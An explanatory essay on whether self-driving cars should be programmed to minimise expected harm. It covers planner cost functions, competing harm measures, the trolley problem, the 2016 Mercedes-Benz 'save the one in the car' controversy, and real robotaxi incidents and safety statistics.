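# Programming self-driving cars to minimise suffering

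## What would it mean for a car to minimise suffering?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software, rather than a person, steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers call its sensors, computers and software together an automated driving system. Such cars already carry passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and the carmaker Tesla both opened taxi services in Austin, Texas, in the first half of 2025 (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026).

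A self-driving car will occasionally face a situation in which every available path endangers somebody. A child may run out too close for the car to stop, or a lorry may drop its load, and each path divides the risk differently between the people inside the car and those around it. Since about 2012, philosophers, engineers and journalists have argued over whether the software should then follow a single instruction to take the path with the least expected suffering. Before a computer can follow that instruction, somebody must define a numerical measure of suffering, and there is more than one way to do so.

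### How the software picks a path

*MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing self-driving systems, divides their usual design into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist thirty metres ahead moving at 15 km/h. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's own path and its speed at every point along it, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow that path. The system repeats this cycle many times a second. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, counts the sensors as a fifth part, but the work is the same.

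A typical planner generates many candidate trajectories, each consisting of a path and the car's speeds along it. It scores them with a cost function, a formula that adds up things its engineers want less of, such as lost time, harsh braking and the probability of a collision. Each item has a weight, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total. Increasing the weight on collision risk relative to lost time, for example, makes the car more cautious about pulling out at junctions. An instruction to minimise suffering would be added to this formula as a new term or would replace several existing ones.

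Some newer cars have no separate planner that engineers can instruct. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software has used a single neural network since version 12, in 2024, to turn camera images into steering and pedal commands. Engineers shape the behaviour of such an end-to-end model mainly through the examples and rewards they use to train it.

Whether the question arises depends on whether a person or the software is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the industry's scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere). At Level 2 the car may steer and brake, but a human supervises it and remains responsible. At Levels 3 to 5 the system performs the complete driving task, and SAE International treats avoiding crashes and reducing their severity as part of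 the system's function. A Level 3 car can still hand back control. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes a car that drives itself through a traffic jam and alerts the driver in time to resume when the jam clears. An emergency that lasts one second leaves no time to hand over, so the software has to deal with it alone, as it always must at Levels 4 and 5.

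### The objective, and four rules that resemble it

Harm, in this literature, means injury or death that a person suffers in a collision, usually on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead). Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. Take one candidate trajectory and number the people it might affect from 1 to n. If p is each person's probability of being in a collision and h the harm that the collision would do to that person, the expected harm of the trajectory is

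H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

and the minimum-suffering objective is the instruction to choose the trajectory with the smallest H. Where a collision could end in several ways for the same person, h is the average over those endings, weighted by how likely each one is. Passengers go into the sum on the same terms as everyone else.

A car programmed only to minimise suffering would stay parked, because a parked car's expected harm is close to zero. To be usable, the instruction must either be combined with the goal of reaching a destination or apply only when a collision threatens.

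People often confuse minimising suffering with four other rules: avoid all collisions, minimise deaths, protect the occupants, and obey traffic law. In ordinary driving, all five lead to much the same behaviour, but they can conflict in an emergency. Suppose an automated taxi with one passenger comes round a bend and meets a broken-down van, with two people in it, across its lane. The taxi cannot stop in time. To the left, over a solid line, a car with two occupants is approaching in the oncoming lane. To the right are a cycle lane with a cyclist in it, a concrete bollard at the kerb, and a pavement with one pedestrian. Suppose also that the planner has the following estimates, and that a serious injury counts as 0.3 of a death.

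| Action | Chance of any collision | Expected deaths | Expected serious injuries | Expected harm to the passenger | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane and hit the van | 100% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Cross into the oncoming lane | 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Mount the pavement and hit the pedestrian | 100% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Steer into the bollard | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
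| Take the cycle lane and clip the cyclist | 100% | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

A planner programmed to avoid all collisions takes the taxi across the solid line, where four times out of five nothing happens and the fifth time there is a head-on crash involving three people. A rule that minimises deaths steers the taxi into the bollard, which kills nobody but is certain to injure the passenger. A rule that protects the occupant sends it onto the pavement. Traffic law, read strictly, keeps it in its lane with the brakes on. Only the minimum-suffering objective sends it into the cycle lane, at a small risk to a cyclist who had nothing to do with the emergency.

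The difference between avoiding collisions and reducing harm also matters in real crashes where the car has no choice between victims. On 23 January 2026, a child stepped out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a Waymo car. According to the company's account in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. A count of collisions would include this one whether or not the car had braked. But a car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph, so braking greatly reduced the harm the car could do.

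Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, which the planner estimates before it acts, and it can differ from the harm that actually occurs. If the taxi crosses the solid line and slips through the gap, nobody is hurt, and a witness might fairly call it the best result available. Over a thousand such emergencies, though, crossing the line would kill about 300 people and taking the cycle lane about 20. No planner can minimise the harm that actually occurs, because it has to choose before it knows the outcome. A single crash is therefore weak evidence about whether a car was minimising expected harm. Each of the 20 cyclists would have died after a decision that was right according to the estimates, and the estimates could also be wrong.

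### What to count

The weight of 0.3 for a serious injury is invented, and a manufacturer would need a better one. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins discussed the difficulty in *The "good enough" ethical setting for self-driving cars* (2016), an essay for the Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation. He asked whether a car should minimise the number of people harmed or the severity of the harm, and gave the example of a car that must either hit one person head-on or leave the road and expose several others to lesser injuries. He wrote that moral philosophers will disagree about which is better.

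Counting deaths is the simplest measure, but it ignores every injury that someone survives. US agencies use a finer measure to judge whether a safety regulation is worth its cost. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the federal agency that regulates lorries and buses, counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, a moderate one as 0.047, a serious one as 0.105, a severe one as 0.266 and a critical one as 0.593. If a serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death instead of 0.3, the cycle lane is still the taxi's best option, at about 0.05 compared with 0.105 for the bollard.

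In other cases, changing the measure changes which trajectory the car takes. Suppose one trajectory will certainly kill one person and another will leave two people with critical injuries that they survive. A count of deaths gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the planner takes the second. With FMCSA's fractions, the first scores 1 and the second 1.186, so the planner takes the first and kills someone. Nobody designed those fractions to steer a car, and many people who accept them in a cost-benefit table would object to that result.

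Health economists count years rather than deaths. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health, and a year with an illness or disability counts as a fraction of one. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures loss by adding the years lost to early death to the years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. Age matters in both measures because a twenty-year-old with sixty years ahead loses six times as many years by dying as an eighty-year-old with ten, whereas a count of deaths treats them alike.

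Regulators have disagreed about whether to value children's lives more than adults'. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees the safety of household goods, issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing flaws in the evidence and a mismatch with other federal agencies (CPSC, 2026).

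Money is the fourth candidate. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the update that took effect on 20 March 2026, puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The US Coast Guard explains this value as what people will pay to reduce small risks, so it is not the price of any particular person. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay $132 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

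Turning harm into dollars puts it in the same unit as everything else in the cost function, without changing how deaths rank against injuries, since the same fractions apply. At $14.2 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone costs $14.20, which a planner could weigh against dented bodywork or a passenger's ten lost minutes. Some readers will think this is the most honest way to build the car, because every planner's weights include such trade-offs somewhere, while others will see it as a reason not to build the car. The US Coast Guard cautions its economists against using such figures as the sole test of a regulation.

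None of these measures captures suffering in the everyday sense of what a person feels. Someone who dies instantly may feel nothing, while a survivor with a shattered pelvis faces months of pain. A planner that minimised only felt pain would therefore sometimes choose the quick death, which is close to the opposite of what people want. It would also have to account for the grief of relatives, whom no sensor can detect. "Minimising suffering" is best read as shorthand for minimising harm, with death counted as the worst harm.

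### Whose suffering

The formula for H gives every person the same weight and depends only on the total. A risk of 0.1 to one cyclist therefore counts as much as the same total risk spread over ten people. The way the total risk is divided among people is called the risk distribution, and anyone who cares about fairness will want the planner to take it into account too.

A car can depart from equal treatment by multiplying each person's term in the objective by a weight. If everyone outside the car has a weight of zero, the objective becomes the rule of protecting the occupants. Jenkins raises a harder case, in which a driver plays chicken by driving on the wrong side of the road, straight at an automated car. Equal weights could oblige the car to endanger its own law-abiding passengers to protect him. Jenkins suggests that lawbreakers should perhaps bear more of the harm, but then somebody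 must decide how much more, and a driver slightly over the speed limit hardly deserves the same treatment as one playing chicken.

Animals are another borderline case for the list. On 27 October 2025, shortly before midnight, a driverless Waymo taxi ran over KitKat, a shop cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District, outside the market where he lived. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo confirmed the death three days later and said the cat had "darted" under the car as it pulled away. But footage from the shop's cameras showed that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds, and that a woman had crouched by the front tyre to coax him out. A Waymo spokeswoman confirmed in The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) that the cars have no sensors in their undercarriage.

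A minimum-suffering objective would not have saved the cat, whatever weight it gave to cats, because the planner can only count harm to things the perception system has detected. If the system had detected a cat beneath the car, almost any weight above zero would have been enough to keep the car still, since waiting half a minute at the kerb harms nobody.

The weight given to an animal starts to matter when sparing it puts a person at risk. Suppose a car will certainly kill a dog unless it swerves, and swerving carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the passenger. If the dog's death counts for more than a thousandth of a human death, the planner swerves. Few people have a figure in mind for how much the dog's death should count, but someone who thinks felt pain is what matters has no obvious reason to set it at zero, since cats and dogs feel pain too. Under official guidelines that rank people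 above animals, as Germany's do, the car should not swerve, but such guidelines are no reason to ignore an animal when no person is in danger.

Another view is that a pet matters only because it matters to the people who love it. In a statement printed by Mission Local, Waymo offered sympathy to the cat's owner and the community, and a donation to an animal rights group. By contrast, *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, has a machine-written label that classes the cat's death itself as the harm.

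Pets now matter commercially. Price (2026) reports in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers' as robotaxi rivals clash* that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, used the phrase in October 2026 while promoting an update to help Tesla's taxis detect animals at night. His claim was about perception and leaves open what a planner should do once the car has detected an animal.

### The trolley problem

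Choosing the option with the least total harm is also the utilitarian answer to a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track on to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die.

Foot compared this with a second case, in which rioters threaten to kill five hostages unless a judge punishes someone for a crime. The judge can save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person dies to save five, yet people who would have the driver turn the tram do not usually want the judge to frame anyone. Foot was looking for the principle behind that difference as part of a discussion of abortion and the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm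 he foresees but may not aim at it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who later gave the trolley problem its name, and other philosophers devised more variants. In the best known, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path.

The tram experiment tests whether the choice between five deaths and one depends only on the number of victims or also on how they come to die. BBC Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* says that most people would refuse to pull the lever that diverts the tram, but surveys have found about 90% willing to divert it. The claim fits the footbridge case much better.

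Jenkins points out that the law tends to be harder on doing harm than on allowing it, so a judge might condemn a car that steered away from five people and into one, even though driving straight on would have been worse. The minimum-suffering objective makes no such distinction, because a death that the car steers towards adds as much to the total as a death that it fails to prevent.

The tram is less useful as a model of a planner's task. Foot's driver has two options and knows who will die on each track, whereas a planner has hundreds of options, many of which begin with hard braking, and only probabilities for their outcomes. The timing also differs. BBC Science Focus describes a hypothetical car with one passenger on a narrow mountain road, with two children cycling towards it on the wrong side and a lorry in the other lane. A human driver would have a fraction of a second to react, and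 might flinch from the lorry without noticing the children. The engineers who write the car's software have hours to decide what it should do, so they cannot claim in court that they acted on instinct.

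## What has the motoring and technical press argued?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, brought the question to a wide audience with an essay in The New Yorker in November 2012, when Google was already testing driverless cars on public roads in California. Marcus expected such cars to become so much safer than human drivers that within two or three decades driving yourself would be immoral, and perhaps illegal. But the car would then have to make the decisions in the last second before a crash. In his example, a car is crossing a bridge at 50 mph when a school bus carrying forty children strays into its path. The computer has only milliseconds to decide whether to swerve, possibly at the risk of the car owner's life, or keep going and put all forty children at risk. Boing Boing's *Google's driver-less cars and robot morality* repeated the example.

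Other writers made Marcus's case starker in retelling it. On the technology site Slashdot, nicholast asked in *How Do We Program Moral Machines?* whether the car should veer off the bridge. Rough Type's *Moral code* replaced the bus with three schoolchildren who tumble into the road during a scuffle, so that the car must run them over or drive off the bridge. Marcus had only put the owner at risk, and this difference can reverse the decision of a planner that minimises expected harm. If going straight on gives each of the forty children on the bus a 1% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.4. The car should then swerve if doing so gives the owner a 5% chance of dying, or 0.05 expected deaths, but not if the fall is almost certain to kill the owner.

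Commenters on Boing Boing anticipated much of what professional sceptics wrote over the next decade. Several said the car would simply brake. Others wrote that a human driver would hit the bus before noticing there was a choice, or that cars in radio contact with each other would never get into this position. One reader spotted a flaw in the example. A car that hits a bus comes off far worse than the bus, whose passengers sit above the point of impact, so a car programmed only to protect its own occupants would swerve too.

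The journalist John Pavlus replied to Marcus in MIT Technology Review. Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction* quotes his prediction that the real problems would be practical ones of product and interface design. He thought that designers, lawyers and consumers, rather than philosophers, would settle what passes for a moral machine.

### The Volvo, the Mini and the tunnel

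In May 2014 Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who advises carmakers, asked readers of Wired how they would program a car that must hit either a Volvo SUV or a Mini Cooper. Robohub's *Autonomous vehicles* (2014) reprinted the opening, in which Lin calls minimising harm to others "a sensible goal". That goal seems to favour hitting the Volvo, because a heavier vehicle changes speed less when hit. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a stationary vehicle and the two slide on together, the impact pushes a 2,100 kg SUV to about 17 km/h and a 1,200 kg Mini to about 22 km/h.

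Hitting the Volvo, however, penalises people for buying a large, safe car. Lin says in *Can You Crash An Autonomous Car Ethically?*, from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that either choice leads to problems. Whichever the programmer chooses, the software targets a class of vehicle whose owners have done nothing wrong.

Lin's wording also leaves out the car's own passengers, who count under the minimum-suffering objective. In the same example, they do worse if their car hits the Volvo SUV, because it loses about 23 km/h, compared with about 18 km/h if it hits the Mini. If each vehicle holds one person and injury rises with the square of the change in speed, total injury differs by less than 2% between the two crashes, and the Mini is the slightly better target. A second passenger or a stiffer door could reverse the result.

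Lin thought the timing of the decision changed its moral character. In Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, he contrasted a pedestrian who dies because a driver reacted badly with one who dies because someone deliberately wrote software that put her at greater risk. The second death looks much more like someone's choice. This is the most durable point in the early articles because it holds however rare such crashes are.

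Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, thought everyone had neglected the question of who should choose. He set out his tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, close to the mouth of a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. The two options are equal for a planner that counts deaths, but one that counts years of life would normally choose the wall.

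Millar did not believe that the tunnel problem had a correct answer for a designer to find. He argued that it is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, like a cancer patient's decision about chemotherapy or a dying patient's decision about resuscitation. He considered a carmaker that imposes an answer paternalistic, like a doctor who imposes a treatment. Some very old drivers might always choose to die for a child, and a devoted animal lover might choose to hit the wall to spare a deer. Millar accepted that a car could not ask its owner about everything. He thought designers should ask only where the moral stakes for the user are high, much as doctors seek explicit consent for some procedures and assume it for others.

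Millar's medical comparison is weak on the point that matters most to his argument. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas an owner who sets the car to drive straight on is also deciding for the child. The philosopher Roger Crisp noted in *The Tunnel Problem*, on Oxford's Uehiro blog, that an override is no help when there is no time to react, so the owner would have to choose in advance and in the abstract. Lin opposed adjustable ethics settings altogether. *Here's a Terrible Idea*, his later article for Wired, begins with a driver who has lost his mind and aims at five strangers. His car takes over the wheel, swerves and kills one person instead.

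Millar's puzzle drew hundreds of thousands of readers and commenters, according to Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars*. He had chosen it because he thought it was hard, but Robohub reported with some surprise in *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* that about 48% of those who answered a reader poll called it easy. Those who would hit the child were about as likely to call it easy as those who would hit the wall.

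### The engineer in the witness box

*Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) presents the problem through an imagined lawsuit in 2034. Noah Goodall, then a research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, wrote it for IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. In the scenario, a driverless car has killed a drunken man who tripped off the pavement in front of it. The car had no time to brake, but it could have crossed the double yellow line and hit an empty driverless car in the next lane. The family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why the car did not swerve.

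Goodall writes that no court puts that question to a human driver, because everyone accepts that the driver panicked. A driverless car records what its sensors detected, which alternatives it considered and how it chose among them. California already required companies testing such cars to hand over sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. Developers would therefore have to defend a car's actions in ways that no driver has ever had to.

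Their natural defence is that the car obeyed the law and did as little damage as it could. Goodall thought this would not help them much, because the law barely covers the moments just before a crash and relies on the driver's common sense. Virginia lets a driver cross the line in some emergencies, "provided such movement can be made safely", and leaves the developer to work out what counts as safe. A car's estimate of the probability that the other lane is clear never reaches 100%. It may be 98% or 99.99%, and engineers must decide beforehand what probability is high enough to cross, both for a plastic bag in the road and for a fallen man.

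Minimising expected harm would give them that threshold. If the car is 98% sure that the lane is empty, and a head-on crash would kill two people, then crossing the line would cause 0.04 expected deaths. That risk is far too high to take to avoid a plastic bag, but very low if the alternative is killing a man. An engineer could explain the calculation to a jury, although the jury might still dislike it.

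Goodall did not think the calculation was enough. In his best example, which involves no emergency, a car adjusts the space it leaves around pedestrians in each district according to what injured pedestrians there have won in court settlements. The programmer means well and the method is efficient, but if people in poor districts settle for less because they are poor, the car will pass closer to them and hit them slightly more often. A Google patent of 2014 raises the same concern. It proposed that a car edge away from a lorry and towards a small car, which lowers the total risk by moving some of it on to the people in the small car.

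Goodall also gave the clearest defence of strange thought experiments: they test rules. If a car must always avoid pedestrians, and one appears in a two-lane tunnel with a full bus coming the other way, the rule sends the car into the bus. He argued that it hardly matters whether this will ever happen, because the case exposes a fault in the rule, and the time to find such faults is during design. He considered the problem solvable. Doctors already allocate donated organs partly by quality-adjusted life years, and he believed the public would expect a rational justification for what a car did, not superhuman wisdom.

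### The Mercedes-Benz affair

In WGBH's *Carmakers question the future of the automobile, the driver and the industry* (2016), the reporter Michael Taylor observed that carmakers had avoided talking about who lives and who dies. The exception was Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance and active safety, who gave an interview at the Paris motor show that October. Taylor wrote it up for Car and Driver and, at greater length, for an Australian motoring site on 5 October.

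In the longer account, *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016), von Hugo says that if you can be sure of saving somebody, you should "at least save that one", and adds, "Save the one in the car." He reasoned that a car could sacrifice itself to spare the people in front of it, but crashes are complicated and nobody knows what would happen to those people afterwards. He also thought automated cars would face this problem much less often than people feared, and said 99% of his engineers' work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

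Von Hugo's reason concerns the information available to a car, not a claim that a customer's life is worth more than a stranger's, so a calculation of expected harm can test it. Suppose there are two pedestrians ahead. If the car protects its occupant, he has a 2% chance of dying and each pedestrian has a 50% chance, for a total of 1.02 expected deaths. If it steers into a wall, he has a 60% chance of dying and each pedestrian still has a 30% chance, because the wreck may slide on into them, for a total of 1.20. A car that minimises harm would therefore protect the occupant, as von Hugo said. With ten pedestrians and the same probabilities, the totals are 5.02 and 3.60, and the car would steer into the wall.

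His argument therefore justifies protecting the occupant in some crashes but not in every crash, because it leaves out how many people are outside the car. Lin reached much the same view by intuition. In Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?* he says he would not want his car to trade his life for one or two others, but it would be plainly wrong for the car to put him first however many victims there were.

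Von Hugo does not mention pedestrians in any of the sentences Taylor quotes. That future Mercedes cars "will be programmed to save the people they carry" is Taylor's paraphrase. Auto Express stayed fairly close to it with *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians*. Other outlets went further. HotHardware ran *Mercedes-Benz Self-Driving Cars Will Protect Passengers First, Sacrifice Pedestrians If Need Be*, and then Brown wrote *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers* for Inverse. The cycling site road.cc added cyclists to the people the car would sacrifice. TweakTown invented a scenario in which a car spins towards a crowd that includes children at a bus station, and told readers that a Mercedes would hit whatever was least likely to hurt the driver.

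By then, press reports had turned a remark about acting under uncertainty into a plan to kill bystanders. The reporters had some basis for this, since "save the one in the car" does favour the person in the car, and Taylor presents it as an answer to the choice between a passenger and a pedestrian. The number of articles adds little to the evidence. Auto Express wrote that Mercedes executives had told it this directly, but its quotations match Taylor's almost word for word, so the accounts probably go back to a single conversation.

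The reaction was stronger because the car was a Mercedes. TopSpeed made most of its argument in its title, *Apparently owning a Mercedes means your life is more important*. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* explained that most people do not own a Mercedes, and that they imagined an expensive car running down someone poorer. If the company promised to save the pedestrian instead, it would be telling its customers that their own car might kill them. In the Fortune article *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, however, Morris (2016) found von Hugo's reason persuasive and expected the policy to help sales.

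Daimler, the parent company, then withdrew the remark. It told Jalopnik that Car and Driver had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. It also issued a statement saying that "neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives". The company said German law did not permit a decision in favour of one person over another, and that other countries had similar laws. It said it had never made a decision in favour of occupants and aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users. Its engineers were working to avoid dilemmas altogether through cautious driving. Otherwise, Daimler would follow the law and whatever society came to accept after a broad international debate.

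The claim that von Hugo was misquoted is hard to assess. Car and Driver told Jalopnik's reporter that it had heard of no complaint, and neither Jalopnik nor Fortune printed the words that his interviewer had supposedly left out. The longer Australian version gives his full reasoning, which softens the remark but does not reverse it. Daimler was probably disowning its manager's remark more than correcting the magazine.

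The statement also rules out more than von Hugo's answer. If nobody may decide in favour of one person and against another, a car may not steer towards a cyclist to spare three people in a van, so a planner may not simply minimise total harm. Yet even a car that brakes in its lane when a collision is unavoidable puts the risk on whoever is in that lane. Daimler had declined to say how its cars would distribute risk, but its engineers would still have to build a planner that distributed it.

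The correction spread less widely than the original story. On 20 October, Morris added Daimler's position to his article but kept the headline. Four days later, Boing Boing told readers in *Mercedes' weird "Trolley Problem" announcement continues dumb debate about self-driving cars* that a Mercedes would always save the driver and sacrifice the bystanders.

Von Hugo still works on driver assistance at Mercedes. *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system* (Baldwin, 2026) describes a ride with him through San Francisco in an electric CLA. When a pedestrian in the middle of a block looked about to step into the street, the car moved over slightly, well before any emergency. Von Hugo had described this kind of prevention in Paris. But Mercedes calls the system a co-driver, and a person must supervise it. The cars that caused the outcry, which would need no supervision,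 are still not on sale to private buyers.

### The sceptics

Alex Roy, an editor at the motoring site The Drive and a record-setting long-distance driver, gave the fullest version of the case against the debate in *Autonomous Cars Don't Have a 'Trolley Problem' Problem* (2016). He listed what a driver would have to do before choosing between hitting a group of orphans and hitting a burning building. The driver must see the situation correctly, know the car's exact braking distance on its current tyres and brake pads, and work out that it is too long. He must also know how the car handles in an emergency and conclude that he cannot steer around either the orphans or the building. Only then could he make a moral choice. Roy doubted that even Lewis Hamilton could do all this in time, and concluded that what people call a choice is a panicked reaction.

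This is convincing about human drivers, but Roy concedes that a computer could make those calculations in time and carry out a decision that someone had made earlier. Marcus, Lin and Goodall had started from that difference between computers and human drivers. Roy therefore needs another argument, which is that nobody will buy a car that might sacrifice them. He concludes that carmakers must protect the occupants "in every scenario, without exception", or the public will never get the safety that self-driving cars offer.

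Roy's market argument is also an argument for minimising harm, applied to the whole population of cars. He cites a prediction that universal adoption would eliminate 90% of crashes. If deaths fell in proportion, each percentage point of adoption would prevent 0.9% of road deaths. If programming cars to sacrifice their passengers put off one buyer in a hundred, it would have to prevent at least that many deaths in dilemmas to be justified, which would be hard if dilemmas are rare. A survey published in Science that year partly supports him, since most people approved of self-sacrificing cars but did not want to buy one. But pedestrians can also stop a new kind of car, by voting, and they would have good reason to oppose one that put its occupants first at any cost to others.

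Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* quotes a speaker who proposed, half in jest, building a Toyota Altruist and a Toyota Egoist and letting customers choose. Boing Boing's writer doubted that the Altruist would stay altruistic, because owners would reprogram a car that might deliberately kill them. The writer argued that the only way to prevent this is to lock owners out of their own software, but that carjackers and terrorists could then override the owner by impersonating the manufacturer or police. The writer concluded that if society wants people to sacrifice themselves for strangers, it will have to persuade them.

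This objection assumes that the passenger owns the car. Today's driverless taxis belong to fleets, whose passengers have no access to the software, and the companies running them already have remote staff. A fleet operator could install a minimum-suffering objective without relying on passengers not to tamper with it. Intruders could still break into the software, and a fleet perhaps makes this risk worse, since one break-in could affect thousands of cars.

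Carmakers and engineers have mostly denied that the problem will arise. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports a typical answer given that year by David Twohig, a former manager at Waymo. He said that journalists and philosophers discuss the choice between a mother with her child and a group of ten people, but engineers do not. Instead, they design the car never to get into that situation and never to react too late, as a human would. According to Caradisiac, Volvo Autonomous Solutions, Volvo's self-driving business, disputes that the problem is realistic, for the same reasons. The French site was not wholly persuaded, and followed its summary of Twohig's claim with "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

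Twohig's answer is close to what von Hugo said in 2016 and has the same gap, because careful driving makes emergencies rarer but does not eliminate them. The Waymo car in Santa Monica, for example, braked hard and still hit a child. The crash shows that a well-engineered car can still have too little time to stop, though it is not evidence that dilemmas are common, since the car had no choice between victims. Engineers who never discuss the trolley problem still decide how hard the car brakes, when it may leave its lane and how much room it gives a cyclist.

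Other companies had been less dismissive. In 2016 Lior Sethon, the European head of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology, said that a fully autonomous car must have human intuition and feeling. Wiener Zeitung's *Fahrerloses Dilemma* interpreted this to mean that the car must be able to make ethically correct decisions. Taylor's article on von Hugo mentions that Volvo and Audi had promised to accept full responsibility for collisions that their self-driving cars caused, though accepting responsibility does not determine which way a car will steer.

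### How the coverage treated the trolley problem

Several writers got Foot's thought experiment wrong. Morris described a person standing at a railway switch as the original version, although Foot wrote about the tram's driver. Boing Boing's writer thought the sacrifice would rescue the trolley's passengers, but the workmen on the track are the ones in danger. Goodall presented the later variant, with the heavy man on the bridge, as the trolley problem itself and had him land on the track's switch.

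These slips would matter little if the press had used the tram case as Foot did, but the French philosopher Kevin Ladd argues in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique* (2021) that it did not. He holds that the case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never conceived it as one. It belongs to an inquiry into whether our moral judgements are consistent and how we should describe an action, which general newspapers and experimental philosophers have both neglected. Articles about cars usually treat the case as a riddle that some manufacturer must answer. For Foot's purpose, the interesting result would be an explanation of why people accept one sacrifice and reject another, which Daimler could not have supplied.

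A worse distortion was leaving out probability. In Millar's tunnel somebody is certain to die, and other writers who retold Marcus's bridge turned a risk to the owner into something closer to certain death. For a real planner, the right action often depends on whether a pedestrian has a 10% or a 40% chance of dying. Von Hugo had based his whole answer on uncertainty, but the headlines omitted it.

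The better articles still established that somebody chooses in advance how a car will spread risk and can be asked for reasons, which carmakers would have preferred to leave vague. Goodall's examples of lane position and passing distance show that this choice applies on every journey. Loro (2016) opens *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* with a motorcyclist sliding towards a car in a tunnel while a cement lorry fills the other lane, but calls such cases "just the tip of the iceberg".

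### From dilemmas to conduct

Once driverless taxis were carrying passengers every day, journalists could write about how the cars actually behaved, and much of that behaviour was more mundane than the thought experiments. Marcus had worried in 2012 about a school bus swerving across a bridge. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, recounts that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had illegally driven past stopped school buses. A car can avoid that danger by following the rule about stopped school buses, without any theory of sacrifice.

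Much of the newer writing asks how safe a driverless car must be before the public should accept it. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) accuses people of a double standard. He begins with a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before proceeding. The requests came faster than the staff could answer, and cars blocked junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The stranded cars made the news, although none had crashed and Waymo reported that its fleet had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Slotkin contrasts this coverage with the lack of news about the 115 or so Americans who die on an average day in crashes with human drivers.

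The comparison is less fair than it looks, because those deaths occurred across a whole country. A few hundred human taxi drivers in one city would probably also have got through the night without killing anyone. Slotkin's better evidence is that, over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads. They also had 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians and 84% fewer crashes with cyclists. These are the company's figures, though Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. The Autopian, a motoring site, calls Waymo's data inconclusive but thinks the cars are probably doing better than people in some situations.

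If the figures are even roughly right, Waymo has greatly reduced total harm, which is much of what the minimum-suffering objective is meant to achieve, and it has done so mostly by having fewer crashes. People outside the car have benefited too. An average of this kind doesn't show what a car does in the rare case where it must choose between harms, but it does show that such choices are likely to account for only a small part of the harm on the road.

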